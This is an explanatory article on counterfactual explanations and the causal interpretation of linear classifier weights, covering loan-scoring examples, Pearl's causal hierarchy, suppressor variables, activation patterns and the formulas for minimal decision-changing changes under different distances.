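# Counterfactual explanations and the causal interpretation of linear classifiers

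## Linear classifiers, counterfactual explanations and causal questions

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by multiplying each feature of a case by a fixed number, called a weight, adding up the products and checking whether the total passes a threshold. Lenders use linear classifiers to score loan applications, advertising firms use them to keep adverts off unsuitable web pages, and researchers use them to look for information inside neural networks. Two common ways to explain what a linear classifier does are to list its weights, which are the same for every case, and to give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to a single case's features that would change the decision.

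People easily draw causal conclusions from both explanations. A large weight seems to show that the feature matters, and a counterfactual explanation can look like advice. Whether those conclusions follow depends on whether they are about the classifier or the person it classifies, and it is easy to confuse the two kinds of conclusion.

### A loan rule and one applicant

Write a case as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each feature. The classifier has a weight for each feature and a constant b, and it computes the score

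w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A score above zero gives one decision and a score below zero gives the other. A feature's weight is how much the score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, for more. A training algorithm usually picks the weights and the constant to fit past cases whose class is known.

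Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with only two features. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times the applicant's savings exceeds 225,000 dollars. The weights are therefore 1 for salary and 5 for savings, and the constant is −225,000. One applicant earns 75,000 a year and has saved 25,000, so the score is

75,000 + 5 × 25,000 − 225,000 = −25,000

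and the bank refuses. An extra 25,000 of salary would bring the score up to the boundary, and so would an extra 5,000 of savings. (Strictly, the applicant needs a dollar more than that, since a score of zero does not exceed zero.) Mixtures work too. A rise of 10,000 in salary together with 3,000 in savings also closes the gap, as does any pair of increases in which the extra salary plus five times the extra savings comes to 25,000. The classifier does not settle which of these changes is the smallest. That depends on the distance function, the rule for measuring how large a change is.

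The weights of 1 on salary and 5 on savings mean that a dollar of savings moves the score five times as far as a dollar of salary. They don't show that savings matter five times as much, because the weights depend on the units. If the bank recorded savings in cents, the weight on savings would drop to 0.05 and salary would look twenty times as important, though every applicant would get the same decision as before. Two sums of money can at least be put in the same unit, but salary and age have no common unit.

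Logistic regression, a very common linear classifier, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score is then the log-odds of the favourable class, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that class's probability to the other class's. One more unit of a feature adds that feature's weight to the log-odds, and so multiplies the odds by e raised to that weight. The bank's rule as it stands would work badly as a logistic regression, because the applicant's score of −25,000 would mean a probability of practically zero. Dividing both weights and the constant by 25,000 keeps every decision the same but changes the applicant's score to −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%. Another 5,000 of savings would then add 1 to the log-odds and raise the probability to 50%. Multiplying the weights and constant by the same positive number can therefore change the probabilities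 greatly without changing any decisions.

### From web pages to loans

Counterfactual explanations of classifiers began with document classification. Martens and Provost's working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011) and journal article *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) address a problem from online advertising. Companies do not want their adverts to appear beside pornography or hate speech, so advertising firms run classifiers over web pages and block the objectionable ones. Someone then asks why the classifier blocked a particular page. Even a linear classifier's weights are little help, because there is one for every word in a vocabulary that may contain tens of thousands to millions of words.

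Martens and Provost proposed explaining a page's classification with a set of words from the page, chosen so that deleting all of them changes the classification but deleting only some of them does not. In one of their examples, deleting six words, including "welcome" and "enter", stops the page from being classified as adult content. Adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set. For a linear classifier, they point out, one can find such a set by removing the words on the page with the highest positive weights, highest first, until the class changes.

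Their condition that no smaller part of the set flips the decision still allows a page to have many explanations, some longer than others. Suppose a page has a score of 5, to which one word contributes 6 and two other words contribute 3 each. Deleting the 6-point word flips the decision. Deleting both 3-point words also flips it, but deleting only one does not, so the pair is also an explanation, though it is twice as long.

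Deleting words is of little use for a loan application, where the features are amounts that can go up as well as down. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its general form. Their opening example is a person who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. A counterfactual explanation in their sense states that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. They call the result the "closest possible world", a notion that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which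 A does.

To find the altered case x′ for an original case x, Wachter and colleagues search for the values that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's output, y′ is the output they are aiming for and d is the distance function. The squared term penalises missing the target and the distance term penalises straying from the original case. They solve the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ, so that missing the target costs more and more, until the output is close enough to y′.

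Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that this procedure requires no knowledge of causes outside the model. They compare the model to a person with beliefs. Someone may trust an acquaintance because they believe the acquaintance is a Capricorn. Without that belief, they would have trusted the acquaintance less, and one can say so without believing in astrology.

### Pearl's three kinds of question

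Nobody is likely to confuse the belief with the facts in the case of astrology. The confusion is more likely with salaries and savings, and a standard classification of causal questions helps to avoid it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining.

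Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, and is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For example, a bank could use its records to answer "How much have people who earn 100,000 typically saved?" Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set a quantity to a new value, which Pearl writes with the do-operator as P(y | do(x)). An example is "If an employer raised this applicant's salary to 100,000, how much would the applicant go on to save?" The bank's records may be misleading here, because people who already earn 100,000 may differ from the applicant in age, training or family money. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot answer this from sales figures for earlier periods of high prices, since it may have had particular reasons for raising the price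 then.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened under an alternative, given what actually happened. An example is "This applicant earned 75,000 and saved 25,000; how much would the same person have saved by now on 100,000?" Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) treats the difference between interventional and counterfactual questions as mainly one between looking forward and looking back. The two kinds of question can have very different answers. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow the example of a person who will win 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting a coin toss, guesses heads and loses. The interventional effect of guessing tails instead of heads is zero, because either guess wins half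 the time, but the counterfactual effect, given that the coin landed tails, is 10,000 dollars.

Answering the interventional and counterfactual questions requires some account of how the values came about, which a structural causal model provides. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which the model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over those variables; and a further set of variables, each with a function that produces its value from its direct causes and background factors. For the applicant, one equation might produce salary from background factors such as training, and another might produce savings from salary and background factors such as rent.

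To compute the effect of applying the do-operator, as in do(salary = 100,000), one then replaces the equation for salary with the constant 100,000 and leaves the equation for savings unchanged. For a counterfactual about a particular applicant, one first works out which background factors fit that applicant's actual salary and savings, then keeps those factors fixed while recomputing.

An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. The drug looks excellent, because 74% of those who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Patients who take the drug survive only if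 they are resistant, and the survival rate among them is high because most of them are. The equations behind the example can also be used to answer a counterfactual question. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, data about associations do not determine the answers to interventional questions, and data from interventions do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions, so a bigger sample would not have helped the officials. Answering these questions requires added assumptions about the causes, though sometimes a partial account of which variables affect which is enough.

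### The model and the world

A causal claim about the loan decision can concern the model or the world. The model turns inputs into a score. The world produces the applicant's salary and savings, as well as the outcome the bank really cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation, using a fixed predictor for the model and a structural causal model of the features for the world. Martens and Provost had already made much the same distinction between explanations of how the world works and explanations of how the model works. They added that an explanation of the model also helps people understand the world "when the model reflects reality", which is a substantial condition.

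Pearl's questions apply to both systems, but they are far easier to answer about the model. If the applicant asks whether the same application would have passed with savings of 31,000, anyone who knows the weights can work out that the score would have been 5,000, and anyone with access to the classifier can run it again. Pearl puts counterfactuals beyond the reach of experiments because we cannot observe how patients who have had a drug would have fared without it. But if a rule is fixed and has no random element, entering 31,000 now shows what would have happened if we had entered it the first time.

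In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's scheme to large language models. The variables are activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. If researchers can predict from the activations whether a model will refuse a request, they have found an association. If they overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have evidence about an intervention. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about individual prompts as largely unverifiable without further supervision. A two-feature loan rule doesn't have this problem, and any difficulty in interpreting it causally comes from the world outside the model.

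The word "counterfactual" can be confusing because researchers in causal inference and explainable AI use it differently. Causal inference is the study of how to estimate the effects of interventions, and a counterfactual there is usually an outcome that did not happen, such as the health of a treated patient had there been no treatment. Explainable AI is the study of how to explain what models output, and a counterfactual there is an altered input. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses and brings them under one definition: an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" and estimate the "then", mostly as an average over many people, and they need assumptions about the process that generated the data. Researchers in explainable AI choose the "then", a different decision, and search for an "if"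 that would produce it in one case. Their assumptions concern only a model they already have. In hiring, the causal question might be whether race affects the chance of an interview. A counterfactual explanation would tell one candidate that the model would have predicted an invitation if their résumé had mentioned Python and AI.

Shmueli and colleagues also class the relationship behind a counterfactual explanation as correlation, whereas causal inference concerns causes. This is correct about the world, since a model trained on past cases picks up whatever patterns they contain. But it understates what the explanation establishes about the model, because the savings figure entered does affect the bank's score, and by a known amount.

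For some purposes, only the model matters. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one next time. Suppose the bank recorded an applicant's savings as 25,000 when the account held 31,000. The counterfactual explanation shows the applicant that the loan was refused because of this mistake, and they can complain without knowing how people come to have savings. Deciding what to do before the next application requires knowing more than the model, because the applicant's actions have effects outside the form. For example, a rise in salary may also increase their savings.

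## What a feature weight says about the model and about the data

People read a feature weight in two ways. Read as a fact about the model, a weight is the effect of an input intervention, which sets one input to a new value and leaves the others unchanged. This interventional reading is exact for every applicant, even if the bank's rule is very bad at identifying people who repay.

The other reading is associational and concerns the data behind the weights. Suppose the bank fits a logistic regression to past loans, and the log-odds of repayment really are a weighted sum of the features. The weight on savings is then the difference in the log-odds of repayment between past borrowers whose savings differ by one unit and whose other recorded features are the same. Because the comparison is limited to borrowers whose other features are the same, a feature can have a large weight and no overall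 association with the outcome.

### Twice the weight and no information

Neuroscientists often train a classifier to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, such as imagining moving the left or right hand. They then look for large weights to find the parts of the brain involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a two-feature example in which this method gives a badly wrong answer.

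There are two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, which we can take to be equally common. The averages of (x₁, x₂) are (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each class, the measurements vary around these averages with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The variance of x₁ is therefore 1.02 and that of x₂ is 0.15. The covariance of −0.30 means that when noise pushes x₁ up, x₂ tends to be low. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, x₂ alone does not help tell them apart.

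For data like these, the best possible classifier is linear, with weights proportional to the inverse of Σ multiplied by the difference between the class averages, (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3),

which is proportional to (1, 2). The useless measurement gets twice the weight of the useful one.

The reason is that x₂ is correlated with the noise in x₁. On average, the noise in x₁ falls by 2 units for each unit increase in x₂ (the covariance, −0.30, divided by the variance of x₂, 0.15). If x₂ is 0.3, noise has probably lowered x₁ by about 0.6, and the score x₁ + 2x₂ adds the 0.6 back. The class averages of the score are still 1.5 and −1.5, but its variance within each class is only 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42. A classifier using x₁ alone would get about 7% of cases wrong, while one using both measurements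 gets about 1% wrong.

In Haufe and colleagues' simulated data, the class label has a correlation of 0.83 with x₁, 0.04 with x₂ and 0.92 with the classifier's score. The 0.04 is due to sampling chance, since the stated averages and covariances imply a correlation of exactly zero.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In a simpler case, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for two features of which only x₁ differs between the classes. The weight on x₂ divided by the weight on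 x₁ is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The ratio depends only on the noise. Measuring x₂ in larger units makes s₂ smaller and its weight larger in magnitude, without limit.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to turn the weights into an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the classifier's score. One obtains it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. This matrix covers all the data, so the variance of x₁ now includes the gap between the classes and comes to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. The other entries stay the same because x₂ averages zero in both classes. For the weights (1, 2), the pattern is

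(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0),

which is proportional to (1, 0). The large weight on x₂ exactly offsets its negative covariance with x₁, so the score is uncorrelated with x₂.

The weights are used to calculate the score from the features, and the pattern describes how the features vary with the score. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for given weights, there is only one way to write the features as a pattern multiplied by the score, plus noise uncorrelated with the score. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the weights and the pattern are proportional, so it doesn't matter which one a researcher examines. Brain recordings rarely meet these conditions.

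A pattern is still only an association. For a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, it is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the class label, which one could calculate without training a classifier. The pattern also depends on how well the classifier works, because noise left in the score affects it.

### Collinear features and penalties on weights

Weights can be hard to interpret even when every feature is informative. Suppose the bank records both annual and monthly salary, and one is always exactly twelve times the other. A weight of 1 on annual salary and 0 on monthly salary gives the same scores as 0 and 12. So does a weight of 3 on annual salary and −24 on monthly salary, which makes it look as if a higher monthly salary counts against the applicant. All three pairs of weights fit the data equally well, because no two applicants in the records have the same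 annual salary but different monthly salaries. This is called perfect collinearity. If two features are closely but not perfectly correlated, the data do determine the weights, but small changes in the sample can change them greatly.

The three classifiers differ only on inconsistent applications, such as one with a mistyped monthly figure. For those applications the weights matter again, and each weight describes its own model exactly.

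Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, often determines which of these solutions training produces. For two identical columns, a penalty on the squares of the weights splits the total evenly. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every split without negative weights, so the result may depend on the software. Penalties also pull weights towards zero, which makes the weights poorer estimates of the conditional associations but often improves predictions on new cases.

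Penalising the weights does not necessarily remove suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues found in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the two left-hand corners and a strong distractor was in the two upper corners. Without a penalty, the weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising their absolute sizes raised this to 0.65 and penalising their squares raised it to 0.76, but all the versions still put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. Activation patterns cannot separate collinear features either, but the features they highlight are at least associated with the signal.

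### When a weight is a causal effect on the outcome

A bank might want to know whether savings themselves make people more likely to repay. The weight on savings measures this effect only if several further conditions hold, and each of them can easily fail.

A feature's weight can be interpreted causally only if the feature affects the outcome, and not the other way round. Coughing gets a positive weight in a flu classifier because flu causes coughing, so suppressing the cough with syrup does not cure the flu.

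The model has to include confounders, which are common causes of the feature and the outcome. Suppose family wealth Z adds to a person's savings, X = Z + U, where U is unrelated noise with the same variance as Z, and a numerical measure of repayment is Y = 2Z, so savings have no effect on it. A linear model of Y with savings as its only feature gives savings a weight of 1. Once the model includes wealth, that weight falls to 0, which is the true effect of savings on repayment.

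A feature's weight can measure its whole effect only if the model leaves out mediators, the variables through which the feature acts. Suppose smoking adds 3 points to a stroke-risk score directly and another 2 points by raising blood pressure. Its whole effect is 5 points, but its weight in a model that includes blood pressure is 3.

That same model may be the right one for finding the effect of blood pressure. Smoking raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke, so it is a confounder and belongs in the model. The weight on blood pressure can then be the whole effect of blood pressure, while the weight on smoking is only the part of smoking's effect that doesn't go through blood pressure. Even as a measure of that part, the weight on smoking may be wrong. If poverty makes people more likely to smoke and independently raises their risk of stroke, leaving it out distorts the weight on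 smoking, but not the weight on blood pressure, as long as poverty affects blood pressure only through smoking. Reading all the weights in a model as the same kind of effect is a mistake that Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the "Table 2 fallacy", because epidemiology papers often print such lists of weights in their second table. It is easy to make the same mistake with a classifier's weights, and usually nobody chose the features with any particular effect in mind.

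The model also has to leave out colliders, which are variables that both the feature and the outcome affect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What a patient ate that morning is independent of whether they have diabetes. Yet working out the probability of diabetes from this equation gives a logistic regression with a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. With a reading of 125, a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has a 96% chance of having diabetes, because breakfast accounts for so little of the reading. A patient who ate 60 units has a chance of about 3%. The negative weight is correct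 for diagnosis, but a big breakfast protects nobody from diabetes. Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable here, and Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two sides of the same coin.

Lastly, the effect must have the shape that the model assumes. In a plain linear model, each extra unit of a feature has the same effect, regardless of the feature's level or the values of the other features. Suppose patients do best on a dose of 5 and the benefit falls off symmetrically on either side. If doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the fitted line is flat, and the dose gets a weight of zero even though it matters a great deal.

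### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Logistic regression has a further complication, even in a perfect randomised experiment. Suppose a coin toss decides which jobseekers get training. Half of the jobseekers have a qualification and half do not, and their chances of finding work are as follows.

| Group | Chance without training | Chance with training | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4 |
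| Qualification | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is the odds with training divided by the odds without it. It is 4 in each half of the population, but for the whole population it is (0.65/0.35) ÷ (0.35/0.65), or about 3.45. Training therefore has a weight of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, in a logistic regression that includes the qualification, and a weight of 1.24 in one that omits it. The coin toss makes training independent of the qualification, so there is no confounding.

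Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The difference in probability is 0.30 in every row, but averaging the two groups brings the probabilities closer to one half, where the same difference is a smaller change in log-odds. Both weights are correct, one for people whose qualifications we know and the other for the population as a whole. So adding a feature to a logistic regression can change another feature's weight even without confounding, and weights from models with different features are not directly comparable.

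### What weights and associations jointly imply about causes

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions brain recordings can support in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015). An encoding model predicts brain measurements from the experimental condition, and a measurement is relevant to it if that measurement is associated with the condition. A decoding model, such as a linear classifier, predicts the condition from all the measurements together, and a measurement is relevant to it if that measurement is still associated with the condition once the others are known. Weichwald and colleagues also distinguish experiments in which the condition is a stimulus, such as a sound, from those in which it is a response, such as a movement that follows the brain activity.

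A feature's relevance in a decoding model does not by itself establish how the feature is causally related to the stimulus or response. If a stimulus affects x₁, and x₂ also affects x₁, then x₂ is relevant although the stimulus has no effect on it. If the stimulus affects x₁ and x₁ affects x₂, then x₂ is irrelevant once x₁ is known, although the stimulus does affect it. Similar examples exist for responses. Combining encoding and decoding models allows more causal conclusions.

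| Associated with the condition by itself? | Associated given the other measurements? | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Not an effect and provides no context | Not a cause and provides no context |

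Haufe and colleagues' x₂ belongs in the third row. "Context" means that the measurement helps interpret others, as x₂ does by revealing the noise in x₁. The conclusions are firmer for stimuli than for responses because experimenters can assign only stimuli at random, and random assignment rules out hidden common causes.

The rules assume that the tests find every association and that causal effects do not happen to cancel out. "Direct" means direct only relative to the measured variables, since an unmeasured step may lie in between. For a linear classifier, the activation pattern can be used to fill in the first column of the table, and the weights can be used to fill in the second. Strictly, this works only if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, because otherwise uncorrelated variables may still be dependent.

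Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical recordings from 18 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They needed both kinds of model to conclude that rhythms in some higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, responded to the instruction only through other brain processes, and that sensorimotor rhythms, visual rhythms or both responded directly.

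### Whether a suppressor variable is important

Haufe's research group has argued for years that explanations should not present suppressors as important. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish two meanings of "important". A feature may be important because it influences the model's output, which for a linear model means that it has a non-zero weight, or because it is associated with the outcome that the model predicts. They argue that a feature should be called important only if it has such an association, because readers will assume there is one. In their example, a blood marker reveals a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. A good classifier corrects for sex, and a doctor who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

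Switching to another popular explanation method often doesn't help. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the importance that a range of methods assign to each feature in the two-feature problem, and most assign some to the suppressor. One of these is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor's value. Activation patterns, however, assign zero to the suppressor.

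In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the outcome and x₂ is independent of it. The best weights are 1 and 1, and the score x₁ + x₂ always equals y. If x₂ rises by one unit in the world, x₁ falls by one unit and the score does not change. But entering a higher x₂ into the classifier while keeping x₁ fixed raises the score. Their argument is therefore correct about changes in the world, but it doesn't show that x₂ has no influence within the model.

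The natural reply is that the model does use the feature, and an explanation of the model should report this. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a feature's importance is "how much predictive power it provides to the model". A suppressor that cuts the error rate from 7% to 1% is plainly important by this definition. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, consider a similar choice for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. They argue that the right version depends on the application, and contrast credit risk with biological discovery.

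Suppose the sensor for x₂ in the two-feature example reads 0.75 too high. Every score x₁ + 2x₂ rises by 1.5, and half of the cases in the negative class end up on the wrong side of the boundary. An engineer could foresee this risk from the weight of 2 on x₂, but not from the activation pattern alone, which is zero for x₂.

An auditor may need both numbers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, might be using it as a sign of how well people work, or using it to remove irrelevant differences between the sexes from another feature. The weight alone does not show which. But in both cases, changing only the entry for sex changes the candidate's score, and some auditors will object to that whatever the reason. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a related point about watermarks in images. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut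 to the answer, or only subtract it to recover the image underneath, and methods that score features cannot distinguish the two by themselves.

The two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output may help with debugging. Their objection is strongest when researchers present weights as discoveries about a disease or the brain, because a suppressor is then a false lead. It is much weaker when the question is how a piece of software will respond to its inputs.

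Requiring each feature to be associated with the outcome can also exclude useful features, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe's version uses features of 0 and 1, which doesn't work because a 1 in either feature makes an outcome of 1 more likely.) A non-linear classifier can use such a combination, but a linear one can't.

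### Activation patterns for non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights to convert into a pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore compute a local pattern for one case at a time, using a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation to the model around the case, which existing methods such as LIME can supply. It then uses real data to calculate the covariance of each feature with the approximation's output, giving more influence to examples close to the case. Dividing each covariance by the variance of that output, plus a small constant for stability, gives the local pattern.

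Their test problem has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and has to determine whether the signals have the same sign. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Near s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, the weights of the linear approximation are proportional to (0.5, 1.5, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets twice the weight of x₁. The covariance between x₃ and the approximation is the variance of d multiplied by 0.5 − 1.5 + 1, which is zero. It is also zero at every other point.

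This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples are given more influence. In a very small neighbourhood, smoothly distributed data look equally spread out in every direction, so the pattern reduces to the weights. The neighbourhood therefore has to be small enough for a linear approximation to work but large enough to show how the features vary together. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation, the importance of x₃ was almost zero.

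Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew the relevant pixels. It clearly beat the other explanation methods when the model had to recognise shapes in varying positions and orientations. But when the background noise was correlated, which creates suppressors, simple edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better. Edge detectors suit sharp-edged shapes, and they failed in the paper's example brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers chose the settings for every method by comparing its explanations with the known answers on separate validation images. Someone explaining a real medical classifier would have no such answers to tune against, and would also need enough representative data close to each case.

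## How the smallest decision-changing change is computed from the weights

Anyone who knows a linear classifier's weights can find a counterfactual explanation with a few lines of algebra. Write s for the case's present score and δ for a change to its features, where δ₁ is the change to the first feature and so on. The new score is s + w·δ, so the case reaches the decision boundary when

w·δ = −s.

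Many changes satisfy this equation, as with the refused loan applicant whose score is −25,000, and the distance function determines which is smallest. The algebra is simplest when every feature can change to any value.

### Formulas for three distances

The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The smallest change under it is

δ = −s w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This change runs parallel to the weights and at a right angle to the boundary. A step in any other direction includes some movement along the boundary, which adds length without affecting the score. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the same result for a classifier with weights of unit length and no constant, where the nearest counterfactual to x is x − (w·x)w. The loan applicant, whose weights are 1 and 5, would need about 962 dollars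 more in salary and 4,808 more in savings.

Another common distance adds up the absolute changes, with a penalty per unit for each feature: c₁|δ₁| + … + cₙ|δₙ|. Changing feature k moves the score by |wₖ|/cₖ per unit of distance, however much that feature has already changed. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore alters only the feature with the highest ratio, by −s/wₖ. If all the penalties are equal, this is the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the loan applicant needs 5,000 more in savings and no extra salary. Minimizing the Euclidean distance spreads the change over both features because that distance squares each feature's change, so the first dollar of change adds almost nothing to the sum of squares and later dollars add more.

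The Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), uses the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. A change counts as small if the features often vary together in that way and as large if it goes against their usual pattern. The distance becomes Euclidean if one first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Applying the Euclidean formula there and transforming back gives

δ = −s Σw / (wᵀΣw).

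The variance of the score is wᵀΣw. The activation pattern, Σw, contains each feature's covariance with the score, so the Mahalanobis counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to that covariance. The change can therefore be read as an association. If each feature's average is linear in the score, δ is the average difference between cases that score zero and cases that score s.

### One case and three answers

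These formulas can give completely different results, as in Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' two-feature example. The best weights there are proportional to (1, 2), although x₂ is a suppressor. With weights (1, 2) and a constant of zero, the average of the negative class, (−1.5, 0), has a score of −1.5.

The squared weights add up to 5, so the smallest change under the Euclidean distance is 1.5 × (1, 2)/5 = (0.3, 0.6). Under the absolute distance, if a unit change counts the same in either feature, the smallest change is 1.5/2 = 0.75 in x₂ alone, because x₂ has the larger weight. For the Mahalanobis distance, the activation pattern is (2.67, 0) and the variance of the score is 2.67, so the smallest change is (1.5, 0). The table gives the size of each change under all three distances.

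| Counterfactual | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| (−1.5, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| (0, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

All three points score zero, so all three explanations are correct about the classifier. But minimizing the absolute distance changes only the uninformative feature, while minimizing the Mahalanobis distance changes only the informative one.

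Under Mahalanobis distance, the counterfactual moves a case in the direction found by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ. For the best weights, this cancels the inverse in their formula and leaves a multiple of the difference between the class averages. The case therefore moves parallel to the line between the two averages, and a feature with the same average in both classes does not change. This holds whether Σ describes all the data or the variation within each class. If the classifier is badly fitted, its activation pattern may have a non-zero entry for a suppressor, so the counterfactual may change the suppressor.

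In this example, the Mahalanobis counterfactual, (0, 0), is the most typical of the three. The data are about 3.3 times as dense there as at the Euclidean counterfactual, and about 6.5 times as dense as at the absolute-distance counterfactual. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) warn that the closest counterfactual is very often an adversarial example, meaning a case altered just enough to flip the classifier. They add that plausible counterfactuals are usually not the closest ones. How much closeness and plausibility conflict depends partly on the distance used.

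It also matters when the covariance enters the calculation. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, describe an earlier method that first finds a counterfactual and then multiplies the change by the covariance matrix. Doing this to the Euclidean change of (0.3, 0.6) gives (0.80, 0). The direction is right, but the change is too small to alter the decision, since the case ends up at (−0.70, 0) with a score of −0.70. Salazar and colleagues instead minimise a weighted Mahalanobis distance, which includes the covariance from the start.

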